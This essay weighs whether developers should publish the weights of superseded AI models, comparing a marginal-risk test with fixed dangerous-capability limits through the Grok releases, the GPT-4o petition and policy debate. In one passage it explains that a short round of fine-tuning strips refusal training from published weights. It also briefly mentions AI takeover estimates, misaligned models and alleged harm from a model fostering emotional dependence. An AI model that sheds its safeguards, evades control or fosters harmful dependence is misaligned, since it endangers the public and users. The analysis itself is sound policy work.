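# Releasing older AI models: lag behind the frontier or fixed capability limits as the test of safety

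## Opening an older model and the two tests of whether it is safe

An AI model has open weights when its developer has published the numerical parameters that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Most of the strongest models are closed, which means people use them through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Developers often replace these models within a year, and then have to decide whether to keep selling access to the old ones, switch them off and keep the weights, or publish the weights.

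Publishing an older model can seem to help researchers and hobbyists at little loss to the developer, since the model no longer earns much and better systems exist. Two tests differ on whether the existence of better systems is a good enough reason to consider publication safe. Under the comparison test, a developer publishes the model if it would add nothing to what people can already obtain. Under the fixed-limit test, the developer keeps the model closed if it can do certain specified dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, regardless of what else is available. A weak old model passes both tests, so the choice between them matters mainly when old models are strong.

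### The Grok releases

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX bought in February 2026, has come close to making a policy of opening old models. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 the company said it would open earlier versions of Grok as soon as the latest one was fully mature, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. Maturity here is a judgement about the new product. It involves no finding about what the old one can do.

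The practice has been less consistent than the policy. xAI published its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, and the repository, xAI's *grok-1*, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Grok-1 was still xAI's current model at the time, according to the chronology in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, an unofficial wiki, which says the weights came out on 17 March and Grok-1.5 began reaching users on 28 March. Those dates contradict TechBriefly's account of the release as an early case of xAI opening a previous generation once newer versions had stabilised. xAI also published the raw base model, before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rather than the chatbot that subscribers knew.

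The August 2025 release fits the description better. xAI uploaded Grok 2 to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as the company's "best model last year", according to Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Consumers had first used Grok 2 about a year earlier, in August 2024, and xAI had since launched Grok 3 and Grok 4. This time xAI released a finished assistant, under a tighter licence. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and non-commercial use is free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model to develop or train other large AI models. xAI released no training code and no information about the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*, so outsiders cannot check whether the company had filtered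 hazardous material from the data.

xAI's model card, *Grok 2*, contains no safety evaluation and no argument that publishing the model is harmless. It gives a download command, the hardware requirement (eight graphics processors with more than 40 GB of memory each), a test prompt and a link to the licence. Outlook Business reports in *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* that Musk presented the release as a step towards openness. Jiang places it in the context of American competition with Alibaba and DeepSeek, shortly after OpenAI had published its own gpt-oss models. xAI may well have tested Grok 2 and kept the results private or published them elsewhere, but the model card alone gives readers no basis for judging whether the release was sensible.

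Grok 2 would probably have passed a comparison test on general ability if anyone had run one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its open model R1 in January 2025, and the Irish Examiner describes R1 as matching or beating leading American systems on a range of benchmarks. By August Grok 2 was a year old. But xAI's stated rule compares an old Grok with a new one, while the comparison test compares it with what is available outside xAI. A company far ahead of its rivals could follow xAI's rule and still release the most capable open model in the world.

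Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, or around February 2026. That February, a user on X asked him whether xAI would open it, and he answered "Yes". This only repeated the promise, though TechBriefly described it as fulfilling the pledge, and xAI does not seem to have released the weights. The systems-analysis.ru chronology, which runs to 10 July 2026, still lists Grok 3 as proprietary. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an unsigned summary of a Reddit discussion, calls the promise unfulfilled; it is a weak source, but it agrees with the chronology. On this evidence, xAI was about five months late by July. A later release is possible. Musk wrote on 20 November 2026 that "We aren't serving open source models", but this does not settle whether xAI will open Grok 3. Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open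 source »* (2026) explains that he was responding to a report about Chinese models inside Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought.

Grok 3 was overdue by xAI's own rule well before then. The company had launched Grok 4, 4.1, 4.20, 4.3 and 4.5 by July 2026. There is no sign that a safety test held Grok 3 back or cleared Grok 2.

### The petition for GPT-4o

The pressure to publish GPT-4o's weights came from users. Twelve days before OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, a group of users started a petition, *Save GPT-4o*. It asked the company to release the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence, "with appropriate safety measures" that it did not specify, and to keep the older models affordable for individuals. The petition was small, with 463 signatures at one count, but the signers' reasons are unusual in arguments about open weights.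 They described GPT-4o as a co-thinker, a source of comfort and, for many, a friend. They rejected OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose the older models, saying that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed in late 2025 to preserving the weights of its retired models, and the petitioners cited this as a precedent. Preservation is a much smaller step than the one they wanted, since a developer can keep the weights without sharing them.

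GPT-4o's critics see harm in the same attachment that the petitioners gave as a reason for releasing the model. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with GPT-4o fostered emotional dependence and in some cases contributed to self-harm and suicide. Neither test was designed to detect this kind of harm. Fixed limits usually describe abilities that a malicious person could use against many others, in biology or computer intrusion, and a warm conversational manner is not such an ability. The comparison test assumes that releasing a model changes little if an equivalent is already available, but the petitioners' complaint was that no other model could replace GPT-4o. A developer could honestly apply both tests to GPT-4o and find that it passes, without learning how it affects a lonely user over six months.

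Publishing the model would also leave OpenAI unable to change or withdraw copies on people's own computers. In ChatGPT, the company can change how a model handles a user in crisis, or withdraw the model, as it did here.

### What publication changes

A guarded closed service is a model that people can reach only through its developer's servers, with safeguards in force. One safeguard, refusal training, is part of the model's weights. The others, which are filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's machines. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets only the refusal training. A short round of further training, on examples in which the model complies with requests it used to refuse, can remove most of the refusals. Even that was unnecessary with Grok-1, because the published base model lacked the product's dialogue training and safety configuration.

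The developer also loses the ability to monitor use. Requests to a downloaded model never pass through the developer's servers, so nobody there can notice a user working step by step towards something dangerous. xAI can see roughly how often people download Grok 2 (9,066 times in one month, on a count from about a year after the release), but not what they do with it. The licence gives the company grounds to sue a business that breaks the terms, but this does little to stop someone already planning a crime.

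The developer also cannot take the model back. Besides the copies on private disks, Hugging Face lists seven fine-tuned versions of Grok 2, one merge with another model and ten quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory. If xAI deleted its own page, the private copies would still work and other people could upload them again. Nor can the developer ensure that fixes reach every user. Outlook Business notes that earlier Grok versions had produced hateful and conspiratorial output, which prompted fixes. A fix to a closed service reaches all users as soon as the developer installs it, but a fix to published weights reaches only those who choose to download the new version, and anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep it.

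The developer of a closed model can withdraw it because the working copies run on machines that the developer or its business partners control. xAI withdrew `grok-3` and seven other model names from its API at noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests under the old names would redirect to Grok 4.3, so customers' software would keep running, but on a different model. Oracle, which offers Grok models through its cloud, warned customers in *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* that after 15 August "you no longer have access to this model". By late summer 2026, a researcher who wanted to repeat an old experiment could still download Grok 2, but Grok 3 and Grok 4, which were newer and stronger, were no longer available from these services.

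That is a real drawback of keeping models closed, and the GPT-4o petitioners were right to raise it. A developer can reverse it by releasing the model later, as long as it keeps the model's weights, but it can't undo a release. This gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, but it doesn't show what would remove the doubt. The two tests are competing answers to that question.

### Lag, risk and thresholds

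The frontier is the set of most capable models, open or closed, at a given date. Capability lag is how far a model trails a stated comparison model, in months or in points on a benchmark, so it depends on which comparison model is used. By launch dates, Grok 2 trailed xAI's own Grok 4 by about eleven months, but its lag behind the best open model of August 2025 would be different. Some other old model from a leading company might be ahead of that open model, which would make its lag negative. Launch dates are a crude measure because a newer model can be worse at a particular task, and researchers have measured lags more carefully.

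A baseline is the state of affairs with which somebody compares a model's risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to that baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people using existing tools have a 2% chance of causing a grave accident or attack in a given year, and that publishing one more model would raise the chance to 2.1%. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points and the absolute risk is 2.1%. Someone who considers only the marginal risk will think the increase negligible, but its small size won't reassure someone who already found 2% intolerable. The marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. The same model would look far worse compared with a world without modern AI, because its marginal risk would then include harm that other models could equally have helped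 to cause.

Releasing a model that lags behind the frontier adds no marginal risk only if the same people can get better models on the same terms. The case for opening old models often depends on conflating lag with marginal risk, arguing that a model adds nothing because it is a year behind. Such a model can still be the most capable one that a person can run at home with the refusals removed. It can also trail in general but lead in one narrow field, which an average over many benchmarks would hide.

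An absolute capability threshold is a fixed description of a dangerous ability that triggers restrictions regardless of what other models can do. These descriptions often rest on uplift, which is how much using the model improves a person's success at a harmful task. "Absolute" means only that the threshold doesn't change when competitors release something. Absolute risk is different because it also depends on how many people would try to do harm, what equipment they have and what defences they would meet. Developers use the threshold as a stand-in for risk because they can at least try to test what a model does, but have no comparable way to count the people who might misuse it.

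### Where the tests disagree

Setting the fixed threshold against what people can already obtain gives four cases.

| | People can already obtain something as capable | The model goes beyond what people can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the danger threshold** | Both tests permit release | The fixed-limit test permits release; the comparison test counts against it |
| **Above the danger threshold** | The comparison test permits release; the fixed-limit test forbids it | Both tests forbid release |

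Grok 2 probably belonged in the top left in August 2025, but without a published evaluation, this is a guess based on its age and on comparable models.

The tests disagree in two cells. One contains harmless models that lead their field, such as the best open system for translating between minor languages. A developer with a strict lag rule would withhold such a model because it is ahead of the others. Much of this disagreement disappears if the developer compares risks instead of ranks, since a new ability that harms nobody adds no marginal risk. A leading model may still have dangers that nobody has found yet, which is a sensible worry about new models but seldom applies to one the public has been using for two years.

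The other disagreement, over a dangerous model that adds nothing new, does not shrink in this way, and it is the hard case for older models. Over time, a model moves from right to left across the table, because other developers publish and what was exceptional becomes ordinary. It does not move up, because a model that could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure at launch can still do so three generations later. So once frontier models have crossed a danger threshold, they will tend to end up in the bottom left cell as they are superseded. A developer can then truthfully say both that such a model is dangerous and that withholding it may not prevent any harm.

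Grok 3 may or may not be such a model. In February 2025 xAI claimed that Grok 3 beat GPT-4o, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek's V3 and Anthropic's Claude in maths, science and coding, but the Irish Examiner noted that nobody had independently verified this. The comparison test would now require xAI to compare Grok 3 with the open models of 2026, largely regardless of how it ranked at launch. The fixed-limit test would require xAI to examine Grok 3 itself for particular dangerous abilities and publish the kind of evaluation that is missing from the Grok 2 card.

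Much then depends on what "already obtain" means. If an equivalent model is available only through a closed service with safeguards, publishing the older model at least lets people use those capabilities without the safeguards. If the equivalent is an open model, another developer has already crossed the limit, and later developers can cite that release to justify their own.

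## The case for comparing a model with what is already available

Keeping a model closed prevents harm only if people couldn't do the same harm with what is already available. If a fraudster who can't download one model can download another that writes equally good scam emails, withholding the first protects nobody and deprives people who would have used it well. Defenders of open weights think this imbalance should decide most release questions. It particularly favours releasing old models, because by the time a developer retires one, others have often published something comparable.

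An argument that discounts the harms of a release because misusers could switch to an existing model must discount the benefits in the same way, since honest users can switch too. A stronger argument is that honest users find it harder to switch. A fraudster can use any model that works, but a scientist repeating an experiment needs the model the experiment used. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that closed developers undermine reproducible research by regularly retiring models. xAI's withdrawal of Grok 3 from its API is a later example.

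The paper gives other reasons why a closed service is a poor substitute for an open model. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to the developer. Speakers of a neglected language can adapt one to their language. Researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, can work without filters that would suppress the output they study. Small firms avoid the cost of training, which the paper puts at about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 series at the cloud prices of February 2024. Some of these benefits require more than the weights, however. Tracing a model's biases to their origin requires the training data, and xAI published no information about the data used for Grok 2.

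### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues also propose a method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. It assesses one kind of misuse at a time, because a category such as "cybersecurity" or "biology" covers several threats with different attackers and defences. One of their two worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses AI to search software for exploitable flaws.

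1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. They also need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models. Organisations layer their protections, run the search tools on their own software before attackers do, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
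4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Nor was it clear that a closed service would catch them, since an attacker's request to find flaws can look just like an engineer's.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
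6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models do not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The paper concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low, but the assumptions in the sixth step now need checking again. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models it tested in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. This doesn't prove the 2024 conclusion wrong, especially about the open models of 2024. But a developer deciding whether to publish a strong older model today can't reuse that conclusion, because the method requires a new assessment for each release, based on the attackers, tools and defences of that date.

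The paper reached the opposite conclusion in its other worked example, sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier techniques. Open image models made the problem considerably worse because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, after which people with no expertise could produce the images on hardware as modest as an iPhone. Developers of closed models could at least enforce guardrails. The paper concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that plausible defences were hard to find.

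An open model can fail the comparison test even when its general ability is far behind the frontier. However, image models that can cause this harm are now permanently in circulation, so a new one with the same abilities would do much better on the test than the earlier ones did, even though the harm continues.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete risk analyses. Four of them, on spear-phishing (targeted scam emails), cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. This information was also on the public internet, and two other studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to it.

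The paper says that the six studies, on their own, fail to show that open models increase the risk to society, though it does not call the studies wrong. The risk may be small, or nobody may have measured it properly, and for several kinds of misuse the paper concludes that the research is insufficient. A developer therefore can't fairly cite the paper as evidence that a model is safe. The paper also warns that its method is an incomplete guide to release decisions, because it cannot weigh risks against benefits and will miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

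### How marginal risk entered policy

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its recommendations on 30 July 2024 (NTIA, 2024). Most outside comments favoured a marginal-risk approach. Support came from Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as well as Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, so it was not limited to industry.

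NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must exceed the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it must come from future releases and add to the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition matters most for old models, because if an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another adds little or no risk that NTIA would count.

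NTIA's stated reason for comparing open models with other systems was to avoid restricting them more strictly than systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The agency was deciding what a government should restrict, so a company can accept all of that reasoning and still decline to release a dangerous model. People who quote the report in favour of a particular release tend to overlook this distinction.

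NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but gather evidence, evaluate it and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the evidence was to include how long abilities introduced in leading closed models take to appear in open ones. NTIA wanted to use this lag as a warning of what open models might soon be able to do, and did not treat it as proof of safety.

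NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly how well future models will perform. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might also appear only after its release. Old closed models are a partial exception, because people have already used them for a year or more and the developer has records of what those users tried. But the records describe a model with its safeguards on, and publishing the weights would let people remove those safeguards.

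The idea was most widely accepted in January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of greater openness should be evaluated in terms of marginal risk. This consensus was about method, and the same section notes that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. It also says that companies or regulators must first set a limit on the total risk they will tolerate, because small increases could otherwise add up to an unacceptable one.

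A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave marginal risk a more qualified endorsement. Its section on open weights presents marginal risk as "one approach", calls it complex in practice and does not repeat the claim of consensus. It also says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", which is closer to the fixed-limit test. The section gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is that newer models seemed more dangerous, which made it harder to be comfortable relying on comparison alone. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition records that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold.

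### Brooks's case against staying behind the frontier

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers on 31 August 2025, Ben Brooks reasons from marginal risk but argues that open models should not have to trail closed ones. He thinks American companies are becoming too cautious about releasing their best models openly. OpenAI approved its open gpt-oss models partly because they were behind the frontier, and released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta, which had long championed open models, delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls.

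Brooks accepts that developers lose control of the weights they publish, and that the risks of models behind the frontier are better understood than the risks of models at it. He disagrees about what to do when the evidence is thin. He thinks an estimate of risk has to include how confident anyone can be in it, and that speculative projections don't justify restricting a general-purpose technology. He argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Many of those measures lie outside the model. For instance, banks block suspicious payments, and suppliers control the ingredients of weapons.

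He argues that the habit creates dependence, because if open models always lag, everyone who needs the best AI must rent it from a few companies. As a sign of how much experimentation openness permits, he cites the more than 140,000 derivatives that developers had made from Meta's Llama models, and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Those derivatives came from models that mostly trailed the frontier, so they are better evidence of the value of openness than of the harm a lag does.

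Brooks would still accept a rule that developers must have a model independently evaluated before release, share the findings with government institutes, and record the reasons for their decision. That is stricter than the procedure xAI appears to have followed with Grok 2, although xAI's policy of opening only superseded models sounds more cautious than his position. If the evaluators find no added danger, someone who cares about marginal risk has no reason to delay the release until there is a better model.

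Brooks's argument is weakest in its factual premise that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". If that is true, his default carries little risk. But the premise was disputable in August 2025, given the warnings developers were issuing that year, and AISI's cyber results make it harder to defend for the frontier models of 2026. His argument about the burden of proof can survive without the premise, but he then needs to explain how much evidence is enough when a release can't be undone. He leaves what counts as "unacceptable" to a case-by-case weighing of proven risks against benefits.

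### The industry letter of July 2026

By the following summer, opposition to restrictions had much more backing. In July 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the original version of the letter, lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face.

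Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but joined within days. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed, though the letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing a model. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never advocated a ban, but that he wanted mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

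The signatories ask American policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes this defense as the only surprise in the letter. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and cloud companies rent out the machines.

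The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of what they release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that defenders need capable models too. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". "Premature" resembles NTIA's "at this time", but NTIA paired its restraint with monitoring and an explicit option to restrict later. The letter contains no equivalent, and it doesn't describe a model that would be too dangerous to publish. It argues against a ban but gives a company very little help in deciding whether to release an old model.

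### What has to be true of the alternative

A developer who justifies a release by comparing the model with one already available has to show that the available model would serve the same misusers.

The model used for comparison has to be about as easy to obtain and run as the one being released. Most individuals don't have the hardware to run Grok 2 in its original form. Suppose the only open model with some dangerous ability needed similar hardware, and a developer then released an old model that had the same ability but ran on a laptop. Many more people could then use that ability, even though it was already available. Price, technical skill and the need to register an account can matter in the same way.

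The alternative also has to be as capable at the harmful task, and the fair way to compare the two models is after someone has tried to make each more harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends additional testing for open models because bad actors can fine-tune them and remove their protections. It also mentions that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. This matters particularly for old models. An old Grok is presumably more like the current Grok than any rival's model is, so publishing it could help people attack xAI's current product in a way that no existing open model would. Comparing what the old model and the alternative can do would not reveal this risk.

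Finally, the alternative has to stay available. Open models mostly do, because people keep private copies, although hosting sites can deter casual misusers by removing a model. Closed services are less dependable, since their operators can tighten the safeguards or retire the model. Releases that rivals have only promised are less dependable still. A company that relied on Musk's promise to open Grok 3, which is now overdue, might have published a comparable model, reasoning that its release would soon add nothing to what was available.

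## The case for a fixed limit on dangerous capability

Suppose a company finds that its best model can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a dangerous virus. It sells access to the model with filters and monitoring in place. Two years later, there are nine better models, and the company is considering publishing the old one. The virus is still as lethal, and the model's instructions are still as easy to follow.

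People who favour a fixed limit think the developer should base its decision on those facts. They also argue that a fixed limit is more practical, because the developer only has to understand its own model, which is already difficult. To apply the comparison test properly, it would have to investigate its rivals' models too. The developer can also write a fixed limit down years in advance, before anyone in the company has a release to defend.

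A fixed limit on publication needn't stop a company from selling a dangerous model as a closed service with safeguards. A capability may be acceptable behind those safeguards but not in a model that people can download. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, points out that most thinking about AI policy depends on the controls that closed services allow. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models are closed.

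### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position close to this one in Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban, and argued that forbidding American firms to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

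Amodei worried most that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger he thought did not depend on whether the weights were open. He worried secondarily about misuse in cyber or biological attacks and about seriously misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open models might carry a higher risk of these harms than closed ones. He proposed requiring all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment dangers before release, and he wanted the tests to settle whether open models are riskier. He also disputed the industry letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, giving biology as a likely counterexample.

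Under a fixed limit, a model's lag behind the frontier doesn't matter, so a developer could publish a new model without dangerous capabilities on the day it was finished.

Amodei had some grounds for describing mandatory testing as close to a consensus. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for it the week before. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American standards body to which developers of frontier models would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Clark writes that the tests would help define which models count as frontier. That definition would matter for old models because, if the body tested only the newest and strongest systems, a company could publish a superseded model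 without any test, even though its safeguards would disappear on publication.

### What follows a failed test

Amodei did not say what should happen when an open model fails. The developer might have to keep the model closed, share it only with vetted researchers, or remove the dangerous knowledge and try again. He mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer, so he may not regard a failure as final.

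Seven weeks earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had been blunter about frontier models in general. He compared them to aircraft and wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards. OpenAI's proposal of the same month was weaker on this point, because its evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Only the power to block is useful for an open model, because nobody can reverse the release of weights, as Amodei acknowledged in July.

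Anthropic's detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is less firm about that power than the essay is. It offers policymakers a range of options for blocking or deterring dangerous deployments. Under one, a government agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases require it to restrict access to models already in use. All three remedies seem to assume that the developer has already deployed the dangerous model. That works for a closed service, but people would already have copies of an open model by the time the agency acted.

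Another clause would require a developer to publish test results whenever it deployed a covered model with materially weaker safeguards than it had used for an earlier model of comparable or greater ability. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only through a guarded closed service fits that description well, so the clause would cover many releases of old models, though perhaps Anthropic did not have them in mind. The Grok 2 model card contains no safety evaluation, so it would have fallen short if the rule had existed and had covered xAI.

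However, the plan's scope is in tension with the argument for a fixed limit. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model without being covered. Anthropic accepted that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability might then make more sense.

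Critics see a commercial motive. Days before the July statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported the charge, made by the Trump adviser David Sacks among others, that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to shut out competitors. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital wrote in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that Anthropic's requests "amount to something close" to a ban. That is an exaggeration if most open models would pass the tests, but fair if most of the good ones would fail, and no one can tell which without knowing where the limit lies and what happens to models that fail.

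Three days after the statement, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya published *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm accepts that large companies can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, but calls exempting smaller developers below a capability threshold "the right structure". The firm also thinks such a test would be easier to justify in law than a rule aimed at openness, because regulators usually care about foreseeable harm and seldom about how a product is licensed. It does not want AI companies to set the thresholds alone.

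### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost in lives

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to estimate the harm a fixed limit would prevent. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* soon after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Greenblatt estimated that if models that actually had this ability were openly available, there would be about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such models were open and the closed ones had good safeguards.

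"In expectation" means an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In most years the extra deaths would be few or none, and in a rare year there would be millions. Greenblatt reasons from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and he thinks that open models at this level would raise the chance of a pandemic of that kind by "somewhat more than 0.1%" per year. Taken literally, those inputs give a smaller figure:

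30,000,000 deaths × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000 expected deaths a year with a pandemic of COVID's size, the added chance of one would have to be about 0.33% a year. Pandemics worse than COVID could also make up the difference, and Greenblatt stresses that much of the expected harm comes from extreme cases. One early attack might also inspire others, as mass shootings have. But he doesn't show how he gets from these considerations to his estimate. He calls it quite uncertain, says it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and believes it is similar to what experts would say. When asked for formal models, he said that some existed, based on surveys of experts, but that he thought they were not yet public.

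So the figure is an informed guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For comparison, a commenter on the essay calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics would kill about 2.4 million people in an average year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add roughly 4% to that.

He then weighs the deaths against the benefits. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the annual damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To match that, open release would have to add ordinary economic benefits worth about 0.1% to 1% of GDP beyond what the same model would contribute as a closed service. He doubts the benefits are that large. If nothing else mattered, he would consider open release at this level harmful.

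But Greenblatt is more worried about later and much more powerful systems. He puts the chance that humans lose control of such systems, known as an AI takeover, at roughly 30%. He puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. He thinks open models reduce this danger in two ways. They let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model freely, study a helpful-only version (one without refusal training) and examine its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths that open models would cause.

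Greenblatt doesn't calculate how large the benefit would have to be, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people gives an expected toll of about 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut that toll by more than one part in 16,000. If the expected toll were a thousand times smaller, the cut would have to be more than one part in 16, which is far less plausible. Even the tiny reduction is an assumption that Greenblatt says he has not fully justified, and he acknowledges that open models could also increase the later danger by helping outsiders to make AI more powerful.

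Two people could therefore agree that a model has crossed the limit, and even on how many people its release would kill, and still disagree about whether to release it. Crossing the limit means that the harm would be great, but the decision also depends on what the release would achieve and who is entitled to accept that harm for everybody else. On the last point, Greenblatt is much closer to Anthropic than his arithmetic suggests. He calls the deaths a "large tax in blood", refuses to advocate such releases, and says that a company would be acting aggressively if it made one without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body.

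His conclusion also applies only to models within a certain range of capability. He thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that accelerate the development of new biological weapons, but leans toward the same view.

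The essay is especially relevant to old models because Greenblatt thought some mid-2025 models might already have crossed the limit. He put the chance at perhaps 35% for OpenAI's o3, if testers drew out its full ability. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so it is the kind of model whose weights people might now want released.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Anthropic's wording about CBRN weapons sets a capability threshold. It describes what a model can do and for whom, and a developer can try to test for it. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm. For example, the Anthropic framework would let an agency act when a developer's models, as deployed, pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in use. A stricter version might set a maximum number of expected deaths per year, and an estimate like Greenblatt's would be directly relevant to that limit.

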